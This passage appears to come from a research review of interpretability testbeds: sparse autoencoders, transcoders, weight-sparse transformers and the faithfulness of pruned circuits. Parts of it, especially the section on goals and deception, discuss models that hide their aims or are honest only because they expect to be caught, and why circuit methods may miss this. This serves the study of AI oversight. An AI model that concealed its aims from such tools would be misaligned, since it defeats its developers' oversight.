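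These activations have exactly the form that SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails under these favorable conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. They scored each SAE by F1, which is high only if the SAE's features are active when the matching true features are present and rarely active otherwise. No design scored above about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations, with labels for the true features, averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

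The benchmark also revealed a fault in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select one feature at a time, subtract it from the activation and select the next from what remains. When the researchers made the true features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features worse, because they had learned to exploit the overlap. On a dense model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction.

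*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a similar experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. This is discouraging for safety work because a feature involved in deceiving developers might be active very rarely.

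### The Sparse Transformer

Synthetic activations do not come from a model that processes language. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, released in October 2026, is a real language model whose units are known. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Each neuron has a key, its row of V_in, and a value, its column of V_out. The layer compares the input x with each key to get an activation, and keeps only the K neurons with the largest activations. It then multiplies each of these neurons' value vectors by the neuron's activation and adds the results to get the output. With K set to 8, every output is a weighted sum of eight value vectors that researchers can identify.

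Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. They combined seven layer widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, with five settings for K: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit. Most of their experiments use the model with 8,192 neurons per layer, eight of them active.

The readability test used GPT-4o-mini to describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most. Given only the description, the same model then judged which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Ten did, so guessing would score 0.5. The Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than the extra neurons. The readable neurons include ones that activate for loud noises and for the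 moral at the end of a story.

Deliberately weakened SAEs earned a similar score in the *Sanity Checks* experiments, but the Sparse Transformer's score has less to show. Its neurons are parts of the model itself, so the score has to show only that people can describe what activates them. An SAE's features come from a second network, so a good description of a feature does not show that the original model uses it. The Sparse Transformer's score may still be somewhat too high, because the test sampled strong activations more often than weak ones, and a neuron can respond to a clear theme when strongly active but to a vaguer mixture when weakly active.

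The model's circuits are also small. For 15 of 16 prompts, 49 or fewer neurons (median 12) were enough to keep 95 percent of the predicted word's probability. Some of these circuits were sufficient for the prediction but hardly necessary. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons could produce "mirror" almost on their own, yet removing them left about 90 percent of the word's original probability, evidently because other neurons support the same prediction. Switching off a small circuit for a dangerous behaviour might therefore not stop the behaviour.

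Researchers know less about the Sparse Transformer than about a compiled model. They know its units, but nobody wrote the algorithm that connects them, and its attention components are ordinary. Researchers can therefore use it to grade methods that search for units, such as SAEs and transcoders, but they still have to judge a proposed circuit by ablation.

### How much width sparsity costs

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a simple law to the loss of their 35 models:

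L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the MLP layer as a multiple of the residual stream's 256 dimensions, and K is the number of active neurons. Loss falls as either increases, but both exponents are small. Doubling the width lowers the loss by less than 3 percent.

The law gives the extra width needed to make up for greater sparsity. Cutting K from 64 to 8 divides it by eight, which multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this, the width has to grow by some factor g for which

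g^0.038 = 8^0.015

so g = 8^(0.015/0.038), or roughly 8^0.4, which is about 2.3. A layer with 3,600 neurons and 64 active should therefore predict text about as well as the main model's layer, with 8,192 neurons and eight active.

The 2.3 figure understates the overhead of sparsity because it compares two sparse models. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Very wide sparse layers also leave many neurons almost unused. In the widest model with eight active neurons, 22.9 percent of the neurons were almost never active, compared with 3.5 percent in the main model.

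Korznikov and colleagues are hopeful about scaling because mixture-of-experts models routinely widen their MLP layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in compute. But they fitted the law to five-layer models trained on children's stories, with one training run per setting, and didn't vary the depth or the size of the residual stream. The law describes these 35 models well, but it is weak evidence about how much compute a sparse frontier model would need.

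### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Because the Sparse Transformer's value vectors are known, researchers can check how well a method recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues measured this with mean-max cosine similarity. They took the cosine of the angle between each true vector and the learned vector closest to it in direction, then averaged these cosines over all the true vectors.

Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a method learns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). All four have length 1, so the cosine of a pair is the result of multiplying them entry by entry and adding:

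- For (1, 0), the cosines are 1 and 0.8, so the best match is 1.
- For (0, 1), the cosines are 0 and 0.6, so the best match is 0.6.

The score is the average, 0.8. The method has found one feature exactly and has only a mixture containing the other.

The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the main model's middle layer, giving each the right number of features and the right number active at once. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, and the transcoder's error in reproducing the layer's output was 3.8 times lower. The transcoder did better in every variation they tried, including other values of K and other ways of enforcing sparsity.

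This was surprising in one respect, because the transcoder has the harder task. Unlike the SAE, it is not given the output it has to produce. Korznikov and colleagues think the harder task helps because an SAE can reduce its error with any convenient set of directions, whereas a transcoder has to match what the layer does across many inputs, which rules out more of the wrong solutions.

Neither method recovered the neurons cleanly. A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, a single learned vector halfway between the true ones would have a cosine of 0.71 with each but match neither. Both methods did find real structure, because matches this close would not arise by chance in 256 dimensions, where the nearest of 8,192 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.24. But an average can't show whether the transcoder recovered most neurons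 roughly, or some well and others hardly at all.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the same sparse layer, which has 8,192. The dense layer had no limit on how many neurons could be active, and it learned only from the sparse layer's inputs and outputs, not from predicting text.

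They then measured which dense neurons tended to be active when each sparse neuron was. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron. Each dense neuron, in turn, drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. These figures are consistent because there were eight sparse neurons for every dense one, and 20 times 8 is 160, close to 150. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons related to body parts, time expressions, and the words "they" and "together".

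Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons. Each dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons mixed into it. The typical cosine similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

The experiment supports part of the superposition hypothesis, because compressing a sparse computation into fewer neurons produced polysemantic neurons in a model of natural language. It does not show that polysemantic neurons arise this way in ordinary dense models. The dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse teacher, while an ordinary model learns from text and may never have had a sparse computation to compress.

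The compressed layer could be a harder test of interpretability methods than the original layer. Its neurons are mixed, as in a dense model, but researchers know what it was trained to imitate. If transcoders could recover the original layer's neurons from the compressed layer, that would be better evidence that transcoders work than recovering neurons that were never mixed.

### Whether a testbed favours certain methods

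Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, meaning that if a method cannot find accurate circuits there, it will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art model. This is reasonable if the testbed is easier than a dense model in every way that matters to the method. But InterpBench's small gradients make the task harder for any method that depends on gradients, so a failure there might be weak evidence about how the method would perform on dense models. Researchers have to rule out this kind of artefact before they count a failure as evidence against a method.

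The SAE's poor score on the Sparse Transformer is harder to excuse. If sparse features favour methods that assume them, the SAE should have benefited, and it had room for every value vector. The most plausible defence is that its decoder could store the right vectors, but its simple encoder could not always identify which eight of the 8,192 vectors had produced a given 256 numbers. This would still be a weakness of SAEs, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better on a dense model.

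The transcoder's success is more questionable because its formula is nearly identical to that of the layer it imitates. Both multiply the input by a matrix, keep the largest few results and multiply by another matrix, so the transcoder could in principle copy the layer exactly. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the transcoder stayed ahead when they changed its sparsity rule so that it no longer matched the layer's. This partly addresses the concern, but the altered transcoders still had the same overall form as the layer. A transcoder with a few active features could not copy a dense MLP in this way, because hundreds of the MLP's neurons may contribute to one output.

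SAE designs also rank differently on different testbeds. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations from the first part of its feature list alone, then from progressively more of the list, which encourages it to put general features first. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this design recovered features best. On the Sparse Transformer, it was the worst of the three SAE designs tested with eight active features, scoring 0.365 against 0.464 for the standard TopK version. It was also among the three designs that recovered few features in *Sanity Checks*, where TopK did best.

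Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead on SynthSAEBench when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of its hierarchies of general and specific features. The lead may depend more on the number of SAE features than on the hierarchy. SynthSAEBench gives an SAE 4,096 features to represent 16,384, while the other two testbeds give it as many as there are to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs always have fewer features than the language models they describe, which would make SynthSAEBench's ranking the relevant one. Researchers can't check this because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

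### Whether the results hold on dense models

The most direct evidence comes from *MIB* (2025). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues ran the same circuit-finding methods on a testbed and four dense models, using the task of identifying indirect objects. They trained the testbed, in the style of InterpBench, to do this task with a known circuit.

On the testbed, the score was how often a method ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The dense models had no known true circuit, so the score there was how far each proposed circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 being best.

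| Method | Testbed (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Gemma-2 2B (lower is better) | Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
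| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

The method that scored best on the testbed was also at or near the top on every dense model, but the testbed did not reliably predict the order of the other methods. Information flow routes, a method that looks for components whose outputs resemble the inputs of later ones, did fairly well on the testbed but worse than random choice on Gemma and Llama. Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, did worse than chance on the testbed but best of all on GPT-2. Across the ten methods tested on all three of the testbed, GPT-2 and Qwen, the rank correlation with testbed scores is about 0.65 for Qwen and roughly zero for GPT-2.

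These mismatches do not necessarily count against the testbed. Mueller and colleagues gave exact patching fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain its low score. The two kinds of score also measure different things, and a method could find a circuit that reproduces a dense model's behaviour without finding the one the model uses. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* similarly reports that pruning can produce neat circuits that were never in the model.

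The evidence that failures carry over is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check the proxies researchers use to grade SAEs on dense models. One proxy, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the SAE features linked to gender. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the known features, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this proxy.

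Chanin then applied the same proxy to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a dense model. At some settings, their scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. A second proxy, targeted probe perturbation, also failed on both the synthetic data and Gemma. Sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of SAE features can identify a property of the text, tracked the ground truth reasonably well on the synthetic data and was among the steadier measures on Gemma. In this case, the synthetic data and the dense model gave independent reasons to distrust the same two proxies.

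SAEs also show some of the same weaknesses in dense models as on testbeds. Supervised classifiers beat SAEs on language models as well as on SynthSAEBench, and Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than plain neurons for locating the concepts a dense model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several such parallels as evidence that results on their benchmark transfer to language models. But researchers had observed most of these patterns in language models before the benchmark appeared, so a correct prediction about a new SAE design would be more convincing.

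Transcoders also do at least as well as SAEs on dense models, but their advantage is smaller than on the Sparse Transformer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found them at least on par with SAEs in three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the reported gap widened with scale. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in six parts of FLUX.1, an image generator, and found transcoders comparable or modestly better at the same sparsity. That comparison used reconstruction error, the same measure that showed a 3.8-fold difference on the Sparse Transformer. The large gap on the Sparse Transformer is therefore probably due in part to how closely a transcoder resembles the layer it imitates.

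A transcoder may reproduce a layer's outputs but compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a transcoder may rely on shortcuts or memorised cases, so that its explanation fails on unfamiliar inputs. Those inputs matter most for safety. One proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, trains the transcoder to match the original layer's responses to small input changes as well as its outputs.

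The risk of misreading a model's mechanism grows when a method spans several layers. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that methods trained to imitate computations may recover features more reliably, but their experiment covered one layer at a time. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders that write to many layers at once, on a small logical model with a known mechanism. These transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. An investigator looking for a multi-stage plan could then see only direct links from input to output and wrongly conclude that the model had not planned.

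## What circuit studies of weight-sparse models found

Circuits in a weight-sparse model consist of the model's own neurons and weights, so they avoid the risk that a transcoder reproduces a layer's outputs through a different computation. But researchers still have to work out which neurons and weights produce a given behaviour. If they pick the wrong ones, the circuit is a poor guide to what to look for in a frontier model.

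### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code that GPT-4 models had generated. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training.

The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so Gao and colleagues could widen a model without adding connections. If 10,000 nonzero weights connect 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons, each neuron has an average of ten inputs. If the same number of weights connect 4,000 inputs to 4,000 neurons, the average falls to 2.5. Widening a model this way lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. Cutting the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width also made circuits smaller, but raised the loss. The team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions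 of nonzero weights.

Each model has one deliberately dense part, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. The table is still easy to read because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens.

### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether earlier code made the variable a set or a string. In a third, it must decide from a file's name whether a program should open the file for reading or writing.

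The researchers defined circuits in very small units. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component takes input from one entry of the residual stream or adds output to one. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that takes input from one entry and adds output to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. An optimiser then adjusted the switches to minimise

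task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how much each extra node costs. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. The team looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer, since e^(−0.15) is 0.86. They also tuned the procedure separately for each model and task, in 256 pruning runs each time, because the first settings usually gave poor results.

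The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of equal loss is an average over these tasks, and it was about as large at other target losses. Circuit size is measured in edges, which accounts for some of the gap. If ten neurons take input from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have a dozen. Both have the same number of nodes, so the 16-fold figure does not by itself show that sparse models use fewer nodes.

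Pruning guarantees that a circuit is sufficient for its task. The circuits were also necessary, unlike the three "mirror" neurons in the Sparse Transformer. When Gao and colleagues ablated only a circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the network, the model became much worse at the task.

A circuit can pass both tests and still reveal little about the task if it consists of parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this problem in five dense models. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. With one of their two methods, the difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their tasks but varied between examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's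 examples typically made up about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example. Gao and colleagues' circuits use units as small as neurons and still cover a whole task, which dense models rarely seem to allow. That would be a considerable advantage if the circuits are faithful.

### The string-closing circuit

The circuit for closing a string is the simplest that Gao and colleagues describe, and they are confident they understand it. It depends on one attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The head multiplies the last token's query by each earlier token's key. The larger the product, the more of that earlier token's value the head copies to the last position.

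The circuit works as follows:

1. In the model's earliest MLP layer, two neurons process the token that opens the string. One produces a "quote detector" signal, which is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other produces a "quote type" signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector signal as its key and the type signal as its value.
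3. The last token's query is the same positive number whatever the text, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.
4. A positive result raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative result raises the score of a single one.

The words inside the string do not interfere because they get almost none of the attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 8 and 19 other tokens have keys of 0. Each token's share of attention is proportional to e raised to the product of query and key, which is about 2,981 for the opening mark and 1 for each of the others. The opening mark therefore gets 2,981 out of 3,000, or more than 99 percent. The last token receives +0.99 if the opening mark's type signal is +1, and −0.99 if it is −1.

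The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on this circuit and on each of two others, which they had chosen because they looked simple. They removed leftover nodes by hand and tested their descriptions by changing individual activations. They also measured what their simplifications left out. For example, the query is not exactly constant. Forcing it to be constant on all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats, so treating it as constant loses a little over a sixth of what it contributes.

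The labels for the circuit's nodes fit the task better than they fit Python code in general. Across all the training data, some nodes respond only to what their labels describe, while others also respond to other things. More complex circuits are also harder to describe completely. To track whether the variable "current" is a set or a string, the model appears to use two attention heads in turn. When the code creates the variable, an early head copies its name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a later head finds the token carrying that name and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues call this computation only partially interpretable.

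### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori, who was then in Anthropic's fellows programme, repeated the experiment on English in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse models on simple stories, each with only two layers. The sparse models had between one nonzero weight in 64 and one in 500. There were three tasks:

- choosing a pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
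- a simplified form of indirect object identification, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark

Drori mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense models at the same task loss. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but only two did on the punctuation task, where the difference was also smaller. Drori measured circuits by nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse models is not just a consequence of counting edges. The circuits also looked readable.

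Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the intact models were doing, and often they did not. There was already reason to suspect this, because earlier researchers had used similar masking to get good results on vision tasks from networks with random weights. Drori therefore invented a task that no model would have learned. After a male name the right answer was "is", as in "when leo went to the woods, is", and after a female name it was "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but pruning should not have found a circuit for the invented task at all.

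Pruning could also remove a step the model relied on. In the intact model, one attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name, as expected of a model choosing a pronoun. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values it kept responded to names and almost nothing else. A researcher reading this circuit would miss how the intact model finds the name.

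Pruning changed the meaning of some nodes. In a pruned circuit for the punctuation task, one node separated questions from statements and helped choose the final mark. In the intact model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Another node was negative for female names after pruning but positive for male names in the intact model.

The most worrying result concerned prompts slightly different from those Drori had used for pruning. In every pruning prompt, the two people had different genders, so two rules gave the same answer:

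| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, samuel urged … | him | her |

One of the intact models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. They were small and readable and performed well on the task, but they did not use the same rule as the model.

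### The layer-normalisation loophole

Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the residual stream to a typical size. The model applies this step one last time just before it turns the stream into scores for words. Pruning shrinks the stream by removing most of what the components add to it, and normalisation then enlarges what remains.

Suppose 50 nodes in the intact model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right word, making 5 in total, and the whole stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal for the right word is 5/10, or 0.5. Suppose a circuit then keeps three of those nodes, which add 0.3, and removes nearly everything else, so the stream's size falls to 0.5. The signal becomes 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The three nodes appear to produce the whole signal, although they supplied only 6 percent of it in the intact model.

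To close the loophole, Drori recorded the scaling factors from the intact model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the three nodes would then produce a signal of 0.3/10, or 0.03, and pruning would have to keep many more nodes. Circuits became much larger at the same loss. In one sparse model they generalised more like the intact model, but in a smaller one they generalised less like it. Drori warned that the pruning settings might have happened to suit one model and not the other. Either way, layer normalisation explains only part of the unfaithfulness.

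### What the critique applies to

Drori concluded that the pruning method was flawed and that the results were weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training was promising. The critique also applies less to Gao and colleagues' circuits than to Drori's own. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though a circuit for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun would then have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation throughout. Their test of necessity would have caught the nonsense circuit, because damaging a circuit cannot remove an ability the model never had. They also used their bracket-counting circuit to predict inputs that the intact model would get wrong, which would be unlikely to work if the circuit were spurious.

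These defences are strongest for the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand. The 16-fold figure is an average over 20 tasks, and most of the circuits for those tasks came from pruning alone. Testing whether a model needs a circuit's nodes is also less likely to reveal that the circuit uses the wrong rule, since the model may need the same nodes for several purposes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. If a researcher calls a node irrelevant, causal scrubbing requires that replacing its activation with its value from any other text does not harm performance. Mean ablation tries only the average value. In early experiments, the team found the stricter requirement much harder to meet. They argued that using the average lost little faithfulness, because disturbing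 a node that matters should usually make performance worse. Drori's results weaken this argument, since an optimiser that chooses among thousands of nodes can find the unusual combinations that improve performance.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats a model's sparsity as one of the factors that can affect conclusions about its circuits. The paper's main sparse models keep a quarter of their weights, so its results may not hold for models that keep one weight in a thousand.

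### Random and adversarial ablations

In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting up models' weights described similar problems and suggested a remedy. Standard pruning ablates every discarded node at once, so it can discard important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score for "him" and another subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning can treat both as irrelevant. Ablating only the first lowers the score by 3, which reveals the mistake.

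The remedy is to ablate different subsets of the discarded nodes, chosen at random or by searching for the subset that does the most damage. A circuit counts as faithful only if it keeps working whichever discarded nodes are present. An unrestricted search could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular inputs, so the commenter's group searches for one subset to ablate across a whole batch of examples. The commenter thought this would also remove the need to fix the scaling factors in layer normalisation.

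In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial ablations on a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into many simple pieces, and trained the split so that the model needed few pieces for any one input and kept its behaviour when a search removed the most damaging combination of the others. The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features. Adversarial ablation is therefore practical on a small but real language model, although this experiment did not test circuits in weight-sparse models.

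Drori wanted researchers to agree on a measure of faithfulness, change the pruning method to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Circuits in both kinds of model would probably grow, but it is hard to say which would grow more. If dense models have more nodes whose effects cancel, the gap in circuit size could widen beyond 16-fold. It could also shrink if pruning has been especially good at finding false shortcuts in wide, sparse networks.

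### Descriptions of single weights

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference version of the single-weight study mentioned earlier, gives evidence about sparse training that does not depend on pruning. The study changes one weight at a time and leaves the rest of the model running, so it cannot create a circuit that the original model lacks.

For each sampled weight, an automated pipeline sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function. For a weight in Gao and colleagues' model, one rule is that the current token is "import" or "from". To pass, a rule must apply to no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must also undo at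 least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply must undo at most 25 percent. The best rule must then pass again on new text.

The study applied this pipeline to four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. In the sparse models, 17 to 35 percent of nonzero weights had a rule that passed one check on new text, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the dense models. Counting only weights whose scores were clearly better than an uninterpretable weight would get, to guard against lucky samples of text, lowered the shares to 12 to 31 percent in the sparse models and almost zero in the dense ones.

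All these figures are shares of the nonzero weights that the pipeline sampled. The study also reports that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but it counts every zero weight as explained. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, that claim would be true even if no nonzero weight could be explained. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules. The ranking of the four models stayed the same with every rule-writer tested, so the advantage of sparse models is better established than its exact size.

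Examining a neuron's individual weights can show details that its activation does not. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activation for "thought" and "believed", which a reader would not learn from a list of the words that activate it most. The rules state when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they can refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters only inside an open string, so no rule about the current token alone described it well, but a rule that could look back eight tokens passed. A weight that mattered only when a character in a story was lying would probably count as uninterpretable, since the rules cannot express that idea.

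A weight can also matter in combination with others even if removing it alone changes little. The study found that weights with small effects were harder to describe, which may be because they contribute too little to measure or because they do something the rules cannot express. Sparse training does seem to make individual parts easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still have no description.

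### How far this is from goals and deception

When Gao and colleagues announced their results on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked how the method could scale to larger circuits. His example was the circuitry for the high-level goals and principles that guide a model's important decisions, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

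Goals would be hard to study with this method even if size were not a problem. Each of the 20 tasks has two possible next tokens and a known right answer, and many use prompts that differ in only one respect. A goal becomes apparent over many decisions, and nobody knows how to write two prompts that are identical except for what the model is trying to achieve. A model that only completes short pieces of Python may not have goals at all.

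Drori's example of the two pronoun rules is a small version of a safety problem. A model that is honest because it aims to be and a model that is honest because it expects to be caught lying could give the same answers on every prompt used for pruning. Pruning might then return a circuit for either motive, regardless of which one the model has. Drori could expose the wrong rule by writing prompts on which the two rules disagree, but this required knowing the other rule. Investigators looking for a hidden aim often won't know what that aim is.

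Researchers would therefore need to trace circuits without a task to guide them, by starting from one part of the network and following its connections. Gao and colleagues estimated how hard this would be by counting the edges between a circuit's main components and the rest of the network. The string-closing circuit has 41 such edges and uses 9 of them, and the team is optimistic about tracing it this way. The variable-tracking circuit has 100. The bracket-counting circuit has 283, plus another 1,217 if one includes parts the team left out of their description. They expect the bracket-counting circuit to be difficult to trace without data from the task, and think the variable-tracking circuit may be too.

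## Attempts to carry findings from sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit in a sparse model to predict a mistake, and dense models made it too. This is the most direct evidence so far that a finding from a sparse model can hold for dense ones. Gao and colleagues have also tried to connect sparse and dense models with bridges, and other researchers have checked whether circuits recur across dense models of different sizes and designs.

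### A prediction from the bracket-counting circuit

In the bracket-counting task, a model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that their sparse model does this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket sets off a detector signal in three entries of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token so far, so it writes the average of the detector signal to the current position. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.
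3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs its attention when no token scores highly. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head adds almost nothing. If the average is high, the head attends to the text and raises the score of the double bracket.

The average is really the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets, so it depends on the length of the text as well as on nesting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the second head responds when the average exceeds 0.15:

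| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two brackets (wrong) |

Both kinds of error appeared in the full, unpruned model. When Gao and colleagues put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made nested lists very long, it predicted one bracket, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the failure is not specific to weight-sparse models.

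### Shared mechanism or shared weakness

A dense model could fail on long lists without averaging anything. As in the string-closing example, a formula called softmax sets each token's share of attention. If one token's score is higher than all the others by a gap g, and there are n tokens, that token's share is

share = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

If the favoured token's attention score is 3 higher than each of the others, it gets 69 percent of the attention among 10 tokens, 34 percent among 40 and 9 percent among 200. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution eventually affects every head that attends to the whole text in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the head's scores are bounded. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a head can keep its focus only if the gap in scores grows with the logarithm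 of the number of tokens. A dense model that has to attend to one particular opening bracket could therefore also fail to do so in a long list. It might also fail on long nested lists because they were rare in its training data.

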